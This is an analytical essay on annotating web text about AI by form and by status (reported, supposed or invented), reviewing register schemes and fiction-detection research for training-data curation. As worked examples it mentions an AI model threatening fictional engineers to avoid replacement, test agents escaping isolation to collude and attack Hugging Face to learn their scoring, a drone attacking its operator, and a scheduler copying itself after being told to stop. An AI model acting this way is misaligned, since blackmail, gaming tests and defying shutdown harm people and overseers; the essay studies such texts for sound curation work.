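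WebOrganizer comes from research on training data. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) present it in *Organize the Web* as two separate lists, 24 topics and 24 formats, and give every page one label from each. The topic is the page's subject matter, and the format covers its style, intent and venue. Three of the formats are particularly relevant here:

- Creative Writing covers short stories, chapters from novels, poems and song lyrics.
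- News Article covers journalists' writing on current events for news organisations.
- Nonfiction Writing covers long reads, profiles, editorials, essays, obituaries and memoirs by professional writers.

These definitions separate the depot story, the news item and the column more cleanly than the 25-class scheme does, but they still leave some invented text outside Creative Writing. Audio Transcript includes films as well as court hearings, podcasts and lectures, so a robot's threats in a thriller could get the same format label as an engineer's sworn testimony.

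The topic list also has a misleading label, Literature, which covers literary criticism, linguistics and philosophy. Stories are classified by what they are about, so the instructions assign a book excerpt about a first date to Social Life. Anyone who selects Literature to find fiction will get essays about novels, and perhaps the depot thought experiment, while the depot story is likely to be under software or transport.

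Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), of the company Essential AI, give each of the 23.6 billion documents in *Essential-Web v1.0* two labels for its type, one from WebOrganizer's list of formats and one from the company's own list of 16 types. The company's list has a Literary/Creative type, for texts such as poems and short stories. It also has a News/Editorial type, whose examples are CNN articles and opinion columns, so the Brennick news item and the Brennick column would receive the same label. A user who wants to keep them apart can use the WebOrganizer labels. Both lists allow a second label where a document fits two types.

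The table shows where six kinds of text belong under these schemes. None of the label lists mentions fan fiction, thought experiments or plot summaries, so the table lists those three under the nearest category.

| Text | CORE | X-GENRE | Functional Text Dimensions | WebOrganizer | Essential AI's own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short story | Short story; in the 25-class version, Narrative only | Prose/Lyrical | High on fiction | Creative Writing | Literary/Creative |
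| Fan fiction | As for a short story | Prose/Lyrical | High on fiction | Creative Writing | Literary/Creative |
| Thought experiment | Opinion blog or Research article | Opinion/Argumentation or Information/Explanation | High on argument | Academic Writing, Nonfiction Writing or Personal Blog | Academic/Research or Personal/Misc |
| News report of an AI incident | News report | News | High on news reporting | News Article | News/Editorial |
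| Opinion essay | Opinion blog or Editorial | Opinion/Argumentation | High on argument | Nonfiction Writing or Personal Blog | News/Editorial or Personal/Misc |
| Film plot summary | Encyclopedia article or Description of a thing | Information/Explanation | High on information | Knowledge Article | Reference/Encyclopedic/Educational |

Fan fiction is harder to classify than it looks in the table because much of it appears on forums, among readers' comments. Such a page could equally be labelled Interactive discussion in CORE, Forum in X-GENRE or Comment Section in WebOrganizer. *COIG-Writer* (2025), a dataset of Chinese creative writing, sorts 51 genres into eight domains and puts fan fiction under Internet Culture rather than Fiction.

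The plot summary raises a different difficulty. An informational label is correct because the summary accurately describes a real film, but the events it describes are invented. A developer who removed every page labelled Creative Writing would remove the novel about a murderous computer but keep the encyclopedia's summary of the novel's plot, which may describe the computer's behaviour in more concentrated form than the novel does.

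### Where speculation ends up

No label in any of these schemes covers forecasts, scenarios or thought experiments. CORE's subregisters include labels for sermons and travel blogs, but none for texts about what could happen. The reduced version adds only one label, Machine-translated. X-GENRE has Other, which also includes hybrid documents, and Essential AI's lists have Unclassified for documents that fit no other label. None of Sharoff's 18 dimensions measures how hypothetical a text is, and no WebOrganizer format mentions hypothetical events.

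Speculative texts still receive labels, but the label often depends on where the text appeared. Under WebOrganizer's definitions, the same text of the depot thought experiment would be Academic Writing in a philosophy journal, Nonfiction Writing in a magazine, Personal Blog on the philosopher's own site and Comment Section in a forum thread. A month-by-month scenario of the next ten years of AI might also be labeled Creative Writing, because it has characters and recounts events in order.

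This complicates any comparison between fiction and factual reports. Suppose an experimenter trains one model on documents about AI labelled Creative Writing, and another on those labelled Nonfiction Writing or News Article. Both training sets would contain scenarios and thought experiments. If the two models behaved alike, the experimenter couldn't tell whether stories and reports have the same effect or whether the speculative texts in both sets caused the similarity.

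### Adopt a scheme, extend one, or record two properties

Adopting an existing scheme unchanged takes the least work. HPLT and Essential-Web already come with labels on billions of documents, so a user can filter them without training a classifier and compare results with other people's. Of these schemes, WebOrganizer best separates fiction, news and opinion, because its definitions name all three and assign them to different formats. The 25-class scheme is better for work in many languages. Adopting a scheme makes sense when some errors in labeling fiction are acceptable and speculation is unimportant, but speculation is too common in text about AI to ignore.

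A second option is to add subclasses to an existing scheme. Someone using the 25-class version could restore Short story under Narrative and add labels for scenarios and thought experiments. The old labels would stay valid because each new subclass would have an existing parent, and a document that fitted no subclass could keep the parent label alone. Annotators would need to recheck only the documents whose labels were most likely to change.

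However, Henriksson and colleagues cite a finding by Kuzman and Ljubešić that more classes typically make annotations less reliable and classifiers less accurate. Wettig and colleagues merged comment sections with discussion forums because language models' predictions were uncertain between the two. Trained annotators of Finnish web pages still reached good agreement with nine main registers and 30 subregisters, so the number of classes is not the only influence. Rare classes remain a problem even with expert annotators, because someone has to find enough examples of each to train a classifier.

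Subclasses also fit fiction poorly, because fiction can take the form of a diary, a news bulletin, an encyclopedia entry or a hearing transcript. If each form needed its own subclass, the list would grow with every form writers imitated, and a user who wanted all the fiction would have to collect it from many subclasses. *COIG-Writer* already has invented material in several domains, including Fiction, Scripts and Role-playing Writing.

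The alternative is to record a text's form separately from its status, meaning whether it presents its events as reported, supposed or invented. The fake diary would have the same form as a real one but a different status. This follows from the distinction between narrativity and fiction, which a single list of registers forces into one choice. Recording them separately also keeps the lists short, since CORE's annotators needed only 56 labels to express the 460 different combinations that occur on its documents.

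WebOrganizer shows that two lists can work together at scale. To test whether they overlap, Wettig and colleagues calculated the normalised mutual information between topic and format:

NMI = 2 × I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

Here H(T) and H(F) measure how uncertain the topic and the format of a random page are, and I(T; F) is the amount by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The result is 0 if each label gives no information about the other and 1 if each determines the other. It was about 0.10, so the two lists record largely different things. A program also grouped pages by similarity, and its 24 groups matched the topics far better than the formats, with scores of 0.46 and 0.13. Automatic grouping mostly finds subject matter, so people evidently have to define the formats themselves.

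A low score does not prove that a second label is useful, since labels assigned at random would also score close to 0. Myntti, Repo and colleagues, for example, gave a million web documents both a register label and a book-trade genre, such as Science & Math or Literature & Fiction. Knowing the register removed only about 7% of the uncertainty about the genre, so the genre labels added plenty of information. But Literature & Fiction was a large, vague class. It was one of the two most common genres for Informational persuasion, a register made up largely of advertisements and company websites. The second property needs a definition that matches the question, and the book-trade category of fiction is a poor way to identify invented events on the web.

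Form and status would overlap more than topic and format do, because most short stories are invented and most news is reported. The status label would therefore add little for most documents, but it would help with exceptions such as plot summaries, memoirs that read like novels, and scenarios written as news. Using two labels also adds error. If annotators got each label right 90% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would get both right only 81% of the time. For a user who needs only one of the labels, accuracy would still be 90%.

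### A proposed scheme for text about AI

The following scheme is an original proposal, and nobody has yet tested how well annotators agree on it. It has six forms and four statuses, so annotators must learn ten definitions.

The form is what a reader would recognise with the truth of the content left aside:

- **Narrative** tells a connected series of events at length.
- **News report** sets out recent events in the manner of a newspaper or news agency.
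- **Argument** gives reasons for a view or works through a problem.
- **Explanation** describes a thing, a person, a work or a subject.
- **Exchange** presents two or more people writing or speaking in turn.
- **Other** takes in lyrics, legal notices, sales pages, menus and the like.

The status describes how the text presents the main events in which an AI system takes part:

- **Reported** events are ones that the text offers as having happened.
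- **Supposed** events are ones that the text predicts, treats as possible or assumes for the sake of argument.
- **Invented** events belong to a fiction, whether the text tells the fiction or describes it.
- **None** applies when the text contains no particular events involving AI, as in most programming tutorials.

| Form | Reported | Supposed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | An engineer's memoir | A scenario told year by year | A short story or fan fiction |
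| News report | An article on an AI incident | A mock front page in a forecast | A satirical news article |
| Argument | A column about an incident | A thought experiment | An essay by a character in a novel |
| Explanation | An encyclopedia entry on an accident | An account of how a future system might fail | A film plot summary |
| Exchange | An interview about an incident | A forum thread on what an AI might do | A film script |

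Annotators judge what the text presents itself as, not whether it is true. Janet Cooke's fabricated news story "Jimmy's World" would therefore have the form News report and the status Reported events if it had been about an AI system. A hybrid document can have a second form, a second status or both. Annotators who cannot tell the status should leave it blank, because a guess would hide the documents that need a closer look.

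A project that already has WebOrganizer or 25-class labels can use them as the form and add only the status, which means answering one new question with four possible answers. To test the claim about science fiction, a researcher could then remove every document with the status Invented, including the plot summaries and film scripts, and keep the news, research and argument about AI.

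## Deciding borderline documents: scenarios, thought experiments, hoaxes and reports of tests

Two annotators will almost always give a recipe the same label, but they may well disagree about a forecast that follows an imaginary company from month to month, or a news item about a test in which a chatbot threatened an imaginary engineer. Such pages are common in writing about AI, and a classifier learns from the labels annotators give them.

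### How CORE's coders reached a label

*Developing a Bottom-up, User-Based Method of Web Register Classification* (Egbert, Biber and Davies) describes ten pilot studies that preceded the labelling of CORE. In the first, coders chose a register directly from a list but agreed so rarely that the team replaced the list with the decision tree.

In *Exploring the composition of the searchable web*, Biber, Egbert and Davies had coders first decide whether a text began as speech or writing. If it was written, coders decided whether it was a discussion among several people or the work of one author or a team. For authored texts, they then picked one of six purposes, such as narrating events, describing information or expressing an opinion, and this determined the main register. The 908 coders each completed a seven-minute tutorial and a practice page, and were paid $0.11 a page.

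Coders following the tree never have to decide whether the events described happened. An early version had one category for non-fiction narrative and another for "Fiction/Personal Narrative", which put novels together with diaries and personal blogs. Egbert and colleagues merged the two because coders would still record the difference when they chose a subregister. But only 117 of about 48,000 pages had at least three votes for Short story, and only 32 for Novel. All four coders agreed on 40 of those 117 stories, compared with 457 of the 527 pages with at least three votes for Song lyrics.

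Two votes were enough for a label, so a page became a hybrid document when its coders split two against two. There were 1,623 such splits between Narrative and Opinion. Biber and colleagues argue that two-two splits reveal real mixtures, because only seven of the 28 possible pairs of main registers were common. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Narrative, Opinion and Informational description were also the most common labels overall, and unsure coders would have produced many of the same pairs.

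The sample texts are more convincing. One opens with "Imagine" and describes being rich enough to build a copy of Versailles, then losing everything. It then reports that this happened to a real couple and describes their house. The coders split between Narrative and Informational description, and both labels fit. The opening could also mislead an annotator looking for thought experiments.

The two-coder rule misses other mixtures. A blog post about the cyclist Bradley Wiggins got two votes for news report, one for description of a person and one for opinion blog. Biber and colleagues regard it as a blend of all three, but the two-coder rule classifies it as news. Each coder could choose only one register, so a coder who saw a mixture could not record it. Henriksson's team avoided this problem in the Finnish, Swedish and French corpora by letting a single annotator give a text two labels.

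### How often annotators agree

At least three of CORE's four coders agreed on the main register of 69% of the pages, and all four agreed on 36%. Most other projects report how often two annotators agree. CORE's published counts imply that a pair of its coders agreed about 60% of the time, averaged over the corpus. Four coders form six pairs, and all six agree on a unanimous page, three on a three-one split, two on a two-two split, and one when only two coders share a label.

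Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because Narrative is so common that two people guessing would often both choose it. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Egbert and colleagues report 0.47 for the eight main registers, which implies chance agreement of about 24%:

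(0.60 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.47

Agreement varied widely between registers. Kappa was 0.86 for Interactive discussion and 0.82 for Lyrical, but only 0.51 for Narrative and 0.36 for Opinion. Coders could easily recognise a forum or a song, but had more trouble with the registers that matter most for text about AI.

Skantsi and Laippala (2023), in *Analyzing the unrestricted web*, note that annotators of several older collections agreed on fewer than 60% of randomly selected web pages. They compare this with 69% for CORE and credit the careful development of the scheme. But CORE's agreement between pairs of annotators is about 60%, so most of the apparent gain comes from the change of measure. Training seems to have helped more. Henriksson and colleagues report that annotators with expert training and native-level language skills reached 80% agreement on Finnish pages, 78% on French and 84%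 on Swedish.

*The GINCO Training Dataset for Web Genre Identification of Documents* (Kuzman, Rupnik and Ljubešić, 2022) describes 1,125 Slovenian web documents labelled using 24 categories. The expert annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, which is good for so many categories. Alpha is a chance-corrected measure of agreement, interpreted much like kappa.

The highest agreement figures come from Bournonville, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Babbar26 main × genre*. Two sets of annotations first matched on 938 of 1,110 web pages (84.5%). After the team added rules for ambiguous cases and went through the pages again, the annotations matched on 1,078 (97.1%). Part of the gain may come from reviewing the same pages twice, since the team did not test the new rules on fresh ones.

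Their task was also easier, because annotators can see a page's layout but often can't tell whether its author made the events up. Babbar26's five genres describe the structure of a page: a continuous article, a list, a landing page of mixed blocks, a page about a single item, or an interface such as a search form. Under its guidelines, annotators follow the layout even when the purpose differs, so a sales page laid out as a product grid is a list. All four texts about the Brennick depot would be articles.

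### Forecasts with characters

The nonprofit AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It runs month by month, and one of its main actors is a fictional AI company, OpenBrain, so a reader who started in the middle could reasonably call it a story. But its summary, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the scenario as the writers' "best guess" and says they drew on trends, wargames and expert feedback. Manuel calls it a report. *The AI 2027 Report*, a summary on a University of Gothenburg blog, calls it a forecast.

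Under the two-part scheme of form and status, *AI 2027* is a Narrative about Supposed events. Its writers present the events as what could happen, and readers can fairly criticise them if things turn out otherwise. The invented name OpenBrain does not make the whole text fiction, because it stands in for a real company in that prediction. The label also stays the same as time passes. A passage about 2025 can now look like history, but it was a prediction when the writers published it and remains one even where it came true.

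The drawback of the label is that it gives a dramatic tale the same status as a table of growth estimates. A researcher studying how stories affect a model might prefer to group *AI 2027* with novels, and would have to use the form label to find it.

Annotators can misjudge such texts if they read them quickly. The *Genre Annotation Guidelines (GINCO)* advise annotators to read a few sentences from the beginning, middle and end, and to skip texts of more than 5,000 words. These sentences are usually enough to recognise a text's form, but they may not include the one sentence in the introduction that marks a scenario as a prediction. The same guidelines define the content of news as something that "happened, is happening or will happen", so an annotator who followed them could label a forecast as news.

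The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a very capable AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which ends up turning the Earth into paperclip factories. He uses the example to argue that intelligence does not guarantee sensible goals, so its form is Argument and its status is Supposed. If a novelist turned the same scenario into a story with characters and dialogue, its form would be Narrative and its status Invented. A filter that removed invented events would delete the novel and keep Bostrom's text, although the machine does the same thing in both.

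### Films and staged tests

An encyclopedia entry on the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* recounts how the computer HAL 9000 kills members of a spaceship's crew before the surviving astronaut disconnects it. Like other plot summaries, it is an Explanation of Invented events, even if its tone is factual. Removing all invented events from a corpus therefore also removes true information about cinema, and a model trained on the remaining text may be unable to answer a question about HAL. CORE's coders had trouble with film pages too. Biber and colleagues reprint an email from one who was unsure how to classify pages on IMDb, the film database.

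News about safety tests is harder to classify because it describes real behaviour in an invented situation. Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, writes that Claude Opus 4 sometimes threatened engineers when told it could be replaced. The model did produce the threats, but the engineers were invented for the test. The article mentions "tests" and "evaluations" without explaining this, so a reader could easily conclude that Claude had threatened Anthropic's staff.

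The article is a News report with the status Reported, because its main event is the model's behaviour, which did happen. It should have Invented as a second status, because the threats make sense only within the made-up situation. However, the two labels do not show which parts are reported and which are invented, and a page with a news item next to a short story would have the same labels. A developer who deleted every page labelled Invented would lose accurate news of safety research, but keeping them all would leave in sentences from which a model could learn that a chatbot had threatened real engineers.

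### A real break-in that reads like a thriller

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing AI agents on hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

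Much of the account reads like a thriller. An agent that names itself PHASEONE10841 sets up a secret message board, and a second agent takes a similar name and directs hundreds of others. Agents that have seen an answer by illegitimate means call themselves "poisoned", and some warn newcomers not to look. METR quotes the agents' thoughts, including one newcomer's "OH MY GOD!" on finding the board. Some readers responded to the agents as characters. On LessWrong's page for the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a commenter asked for the name of an agent that had refused to take part, so that people could honour "virtuous agents".

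The rest of the document clearly establishes its status as Reported. METR describes its access, funding and data, which included more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. It warns that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The quoted thoughts come from written records of the agents' reasoning. The main form is Explanation, because METR set out to answer specific questions about the incident, and Narrative is a reasonable second form.

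Labeling the whole document Reported hides some reconstruction. An illustration near the start follows a typical agent from discovering the board to joining the attack, but its three quotations come from three different agents. Some other thoughts are paraphrases, because OpenAI limited direct quotations to thirty. METR discloses all this, but someone who saw only the illustration could mistake it for the record of one agent.

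### Hoaxes, satire and stories without a notice

If a prankster posted the Brennick depot news item on a local website as real, it would get the labels News report and Reported, the same labels as Janet Cooke's fabricated article. This puts a falsehood among the true reports, so a developer who wants only true ones will need a separate fact-check.

If a satirical magazine printed the same item, its status would be Invented, because the magazine expects readers to recognise the joke. The dateline and the quotation from the operator would still suggest Reported. Annotators who know the magazine will label the item correctly, but those who see only the cleaned text may mistake it for an ordinary report.

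Fan fiction without a notice raises a similar problem. The story of Marit and the scheduler would probably strike most readers as fiction wherever it appeared. A first-person version on a technicians' forum might not:

> Our scheduler copied itself to the backup box last night after I told it to stop. I pulled the breaker. Has anyone else seen this?

This post could be a true account, a hoax or the first instalment of a story. If it appeared in the forum's fiction section, the status is Invented. If annotators find no such clue, they should leave the status blank. As a result, the most realistic stories will tend to drop out of the labelled set, and the fiction left for training a classifier will mostly be easy to recognise.

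### Four questions for annotators

These cases suggest that annotators should ask questions in a fixed order. Before starting, they should separate texts that merely share a page, as GINCO's annotators do. For example, they should split a review from the forum thread that follows it, but treat a column that reports an incident and then argues about it as one text.

1. **Does the text assert that the main AI events happened?** If so, the status is Reported. If not, the annotator chooses among the scheme's other statuses, or leaves the status blank when the text gives no clue. A prediction stays Supposed after its date has passed.
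2. **Who asserts it?** Claims by the writer count, and so do claims by a source that the writer passes on without objection. Claims by a character or a fictional narrator do not. If a writer or publisher later corrects the text, the correction decides the main status, and the original claim supplies a second one.
3. **Does the text tell the invented part or quote it?** A text that describes somebody else's invention, such as a film or a test scenario, keeps the form of the surrounding text. If a real AI system acted within the invented situation, the status is Reported first and Invented second.
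4. **What is the main purpose?** The answer decides the form. A text with two purposes of similar weight gets two forms.

Purpose comes last because it is a weak guide to whether a document is factual, speculative or fictional. A writer can argue from a real accident, an imagined one or a scene in a film. CORE's coders chose a purpose early, which worked well enough for main registers but left their decision tree with no step for deciding whether the content was invented.

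### The drone test that never took place

The questions are most useful for a text whose status changed after publication. At a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a drone that earned points for destroying targets, but whose human operator sometimes refused permission to attack. "So what did it do? It killed the operator", he said, according to Verdict. The society's account of the talk, which Willison (2023) copied, called this a simulated test, so even the original version did not report a real death.

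The story spread quickly. On 2 June the society added a notice, which Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* reproduces. According to the notice, Hamilton had misspoken, and the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

TWZ's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Drone Went Full Terminator In Air Force Test* relays the colonel's account and remarks that it sounds like something out of the Terminator films. An update on the same page gives the society's correction. The annotator should treat the page as one text because the update concerns the same story and comes from the same publisher.

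The main AI event is the drone's attack on its operator during a test. The original article presents the test as real, so the answer to the first question is provisionally Reported. The second question changes the main status to Supposed, with Reported as the secondary status, because of a later correction. The claim began with Hamilton, and the society and TWZ passed it on. TWZ then published the society's statement that the test was hypothetical.

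The third question adds no label. The Terminator films are fiction, but the article mentions them only as a comparison and does not recount their plots. Hamilton's thought experiment is part of a news story, so it does not make the page an Argument. On the fourth question, the article's purpose is to inform readers about a recent talk and what it revealed. The final labels are News report, with Supposed first and Reported second.

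The main status should reflect what a careful reader believes at the end of the page, so it should not be Reported even if most of the article's sentences treat the test as real. The second status is still worth keeping, because a developer may want to treat a corrected story differently from an ordinary thought experiment. Slocum and colleagues found that a warning in a document often fails to stop a model from absorbing plausible false claims.

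A copy of the article from before the correction would be labelled Reported only, as would a copy from which a cleaning program has cut the update. An annotator who reads only the first paragraphs of the corrected version will wrongly give it the same label. A web corpus may well contain both versions, and they should have different labels because they make different claims. Full Fact's page needs no Reported label because it never presents the test as real.

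### Noise or a real mixture

People who treat disagreement between annotators as noise want better instructions, and some evidence supports them. CORE's team merged technical and non-technical discussions because coders could not reliably separate them. Babbar26's annotators agreed much more often after the team added rules. Henriksson and colleagues also found that removing uncertain documents greatly improves a classifier's scores.

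Yet a rule can produce agreement without making the label more informative. The GINCO guidelines discuss a text about wine that an annotator believes is an advertisement because it appears beside a price in a winemaker's online shop. If the wording is neutral, the guidelines require Information/Explanation as the main label and Promotion as the second, because a classifier can learn from the wording but not from an annotator's intuition. Two annotators who follow the rule will agree, even if both think the page's real purpose is to sell wine.

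This rule would do more harm to status labels. A good hoax and a realistic story are both worded like a report, so annotators who went by wording alone would label both Reported, which is correct only for the hoax. Annotators would do better to label each text twice, first from the cleaned text that the classifier will see and then with the original page open. If the labels differ, nobody could be expected to classify the document from the cleaned text.

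The other view is that annotators disagree because the text is mixed. Henriksson and colleagues estimate that up to a quarter of web documents are hybrids, and describe the ambiguity as inherent in web registers. On this view, forcing a single answer would throw away information. This view fits disagreements about form well. If two annotators call the Brennick column news and two call it an argument, both pairs have noticed something true, and the column should have both labels.

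The same vote about status can instead reflect uncertainty. If two annotators believe the technician's forum post and two think it is a story, they are guessing about a fact they can't see, and their split doesn't mean that the post is half reported and half invented. Giving the post both labels would group it with Leistner's article, which does mix invented content with real events.

Annotators could separate the two situations by marking the passage that decided their answer. In Leistner's article, one annotator might mark the threat and another the imaginary engineers. Because the passages differ, both statuses apply. On the forum, all four annotators would probably mark the same sentence about the scheduler but read it differently, so they would need more context or should leave the label blank.

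A project can also test how much of the disagreement among its annotators is noise. It could give one group the four questions and another only the definitions, then have both label the same pages, excluding any used to write the questions. If annotators in the first group agreed with each other more often, the questions would have removed some noise. Pages on which trained annotators still disagreed would be worth keeping with all their votes, because a single label would overstate the annotators' certainty.

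## The signs in a text that show whether it is invented, supposed or reported

A classifier usually has only the cleaned text, while an annotator who is unsure about a document can open the original page or look up its publisher. The events must therefore be classified as invented, supposed or reported from the wording alone. Stories, forecasts, news and opinion tend to use different words, but every sign of one kind of text also appears in the others.

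### Bodies, senses and other people's thoughts

The story about the Brennick depot might continue like this.

> Marit's hands were cold. Behind her a relay clicked, and she knew before she turned that the scheduler had felt her reach for the breaker.

The passage is in the past tense, uses third-person pronouns and mentions hands, cold and a click. It also states flatly what Marit knew. A reporter could learn this only by asking her, and would normally write that Marit said she had realised it. Ann Banfield, whose work Roland and So summarise, called such grammatical marks of fiction "signposts".

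In *Fiction's Functions*, the literary scholar Andrew Piper tested such signs on 20,344 nineteenth-century documents from the HathiTrust digital library. One program counted the percentage of words in categories such as pronouns, perception and anxiety, and another turned the counts into readable rules. One rule labels a document non-fiction if personal pronouns make up at most 7.23% of its words, verbs make up at most 11%, and exclamation marks are very rare. It applied to 6,524 documents and was wrong about 68 of them. All the rules together reached an F1 of 0.93.

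Pronouns and exclamation marks partly reflect dialogue, so Piper repeated the test without pronouns and dialogue punctuation. The classification then depended heavily on words about seeing, hearing or feeling. Documents in which these made up more than 2.01% of the words were fiction 77% of the time. A rule that combined past and future tense with words for friends and anxiety was right 91% of the time.

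*The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (Piper and Zhou, 2024) extended the tests to fan fiction, folk tales and novels from India, Nigeria and South Africa. Nouns for body parts and verbs of touching or perceiving were among the strongest signs in most collections. On a balanced sample of random book pages, the F1 was 0.89. Piper and Zhou also trained BERT, an early language model, on short passages from recent books. It reached 0.80 from a single sentence and 0.90 from five, so even a fragment of a page is useful evidence.

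Memoirs are a harder test, because they too have a narrator with thoughts and a body. The classifier separated first-person novels from memoirs with an F1 of 0.96. But the novels outnumbered the memoirs by 1,025 to 229, so a program that called every book a novel would score about 0.90 for fiction. Piper and Zhou got a higher score, 0.998, when they compared fan fiction with true stories from Reddit. Since all the fan fiction came from one website and all the true stories from another, the classifier may have learned to recognise the sites.

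Dialogue can also distort measures that seem unrelated to it. The literary scholar Ted Underwood used BERT to estimate how likely each sentence in a book was to follow the one before. Sentences in biographies followed each other more predictably than sentences in fiction. Underwood warns that dialogue may explain this difference, because BERT tends to give lower scores to pairs of short sentences.

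### Serial novels beside the news

Feldkamp and colleagues labelled 650 Danish newspaper articles as fiction and 744 as non-fiction. The annotators matched articles to known serials or checked the layout of the scanned page, so the labels did not depend on the linguistic features being tested.

| Evidence available to the classifier | F1 for fiction |
|---|---|
| Frequencies of the 100 most common words | 0.85 |
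| Weighted counts of up to 5,000 words | 0.87 |
| Hand-picked linguistic features | 0.84 |
| Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from a text | 0.91 |

The hand-picked features did slightly worse than the embeddings but are much easier to interpret. Personal pronouns contributed most to the classifier's decisions, followed by the ratio of nouns to verbs, then emotional intensity and average word length. The fiction had more pronouns and its emotional tone varied more, while the journalism had more nouns, more passive verbs and longer words. Measures of sentence complexity and vocabulary variety helped little.

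The team did not split any serial between the training and test sets, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising a recurring character. Phrases such as "to be continued" did help it somewhat. The researchers had used these phrases to find some of the fiction and left them in the text, reasoning that a program searching real newspapers would find them too, but many stories on the web have no such marker.

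### Counting features across a whole crawl

Douglas Biber's approach to register compares how often grammatical features occur, and it used to be too slow for a web crawl. Alkiek, Zhu and colleagues (2025) present two tools for this analysis in *Neurobiber*. BiberPlus analyses the grammar of a text and counts 96 features, including passives, contractions and first-person pronouns. Neurobiber is a neural network trained to predict BiberPlus's output, which it does with an F1 of 0.97. It would need about 13.6 days to process 1.1 trillion tokens of web text on eight graphics processors, compared with about 756 days for an older program running eight copies on ordinary processors.

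Neurobiber is faster than BiberPlus but less informative. It records only whether a feature is present in a stretch of text, and it marks a long document as having a feature if any 512-token stretch has it. Most long documents contain at least one pronoun and one passive, so these marks do little to separate registers, which differ in how often the features occur. Someone sorting long documents should keep the results for each stretch separate or use BiberPlus.

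Alkiek and colleagues also tried the features on CORE, the hand-labelled web corpus, without giving the program any register labels. They reduced the 96 features to the few axes along which texts varied most. One axis separated discussion forums from technical reports and encyclopedia articles. But the most important axis put short stories close to speeches, interviews and some opinion texts, which also express a personal stance. Feature counts can still help separate a story from a column, but a classifier needs labelled examples of both to learn which counts matter.

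### Why a high narrativity score does not mean fiction

Johnson and colleagues built NarraBERT to measure narrativity rather than fiction. Five of its eleven dimensions concern agency: focalization (how far the text shows events through one character's eyes), emotion, thought, conflict and change in a character's condition. Four concern setting: concreteness, sensory detail and how firmly the text places the reader in a time and in a location. NarraBERT scores these nine from 1 to 5. The other two are whether the text puts a pair of neighbouring events in order and whether one event causes or enables the other.

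The team rated 400 three-sentence passages from the Dolma corpus by hand and used the ratings to check the language model Gemma, which then labelled 25,000 more passages. They trained two smaller models, together called NarraBERT, on Gemma's labels and applied them to about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents.

Agreement between people, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, averaged 0.75 for agency and 0.69 for setting. By the same measure, agreement between NarraBERT and people averaged 0.68 over the nine dimensions, ranging from 0.52 for sensory detail to 0.78 for focalization. NarraBERT's scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.57 of a point. Its F1 on event pairs was 0.77 for order and 0.73 for cause. These results are respectable for such subjective judgements, but one researcher supplied the human ratings for the final check, so the results partly measure agreement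 with that person.

Text from Reddit and from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, scored high on focalization and conflict but low on grounding in time. Wikipedia showed the opposite pattern. Among WebOrganizer's formats, Creative Writing scored high on focalization, but so did personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. Scores within Creative Writing varied about as much as scores across the whole corpus. The team deliberately sampled a higher share of narrative passages than Dolma contains, so the results cannot show what share of web text is narrative.

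A high score doesn't show whether a text is fiction, because none of the dimensions measures whether the events took place. Johnson and colleagues' examples of the most extreme scores include a court report from Norwich in which a doorman describes a woman throwing a punch. It scores almost as far from the average as a passage whose narrator stands frozen in a café, listening to a man scream. Looking inside a language model for the signal wouldn't help either, because the components that Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* respond to narrativity, which true stories also have.

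A very low score is more useful, because few short stories lack characters, conflict and events altogether. A low score on all three is fair evidence that a text is not a conventional story, though it is weaker evidence against fiction written as an encyclopedia entry.

### Conditionals, hedges and future dates

Speculation has signs of its own, as in this forecast.

> If the depot adds a second scheduler in 2031, the two might start to bargain over loading bays, and staff would probably notice only when deliveries slipped.

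The signs here are a conditional, a future date, two modal verbs and "probably". Researchers have collected long lists of hedges, the words writers use to soften a claim. The lists in *Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (2025) include modal verbs such as "could" and "might", verbs such as "suggest" and "suspect", and nouns such as "hypothesis".

A classifier that only counted these words would make many mistakes. Katerenchuk and Levitan (2024), in *You should probably read this*, point out that the same expressions do not always signal uncertainty. For example, "The depot could hold 900 pallets" states a capacity. Hedges are also common in fiction, where characters wonder and guess. When Piper compared recent third-person novels with histories, tentative words helped to identify the novels. Among the books with many words for perception and the body, all 116 that exceeded the threshold for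 tentative words were novels.

The reason for the uncertainty also matters. *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, where there is too little information to tell whether a statement is true, from hypothetical uncertainty, which knowing the answer would not resolve. The uncertainty is epistemic when a reporter writes that a technician may have left a door open, and hypothetical when a philosopher writes "suppose a technician leaves the door open". The CoNLL-2010 shared task, a research competition in detecting hedges, made a similar distinction. According to *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024), its categories separated conditional cues from cues that a fact is unknown and cues that somebody merely believes it. Conditional cues are the best sign of a thought experiment.

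A document can also present one event as certain and another as only possible. Researchers who study event factuality therefore label each event separately. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) describes one such system, which labels an event as certain, probable or possible, and as positive or negative, according to a particular source. In the sentence "The scheduler copied itself and did not delete the log, but it may have sent an alert," the copying is certain and positive, the deletion is certain and negative, and the alert is possible and positive.

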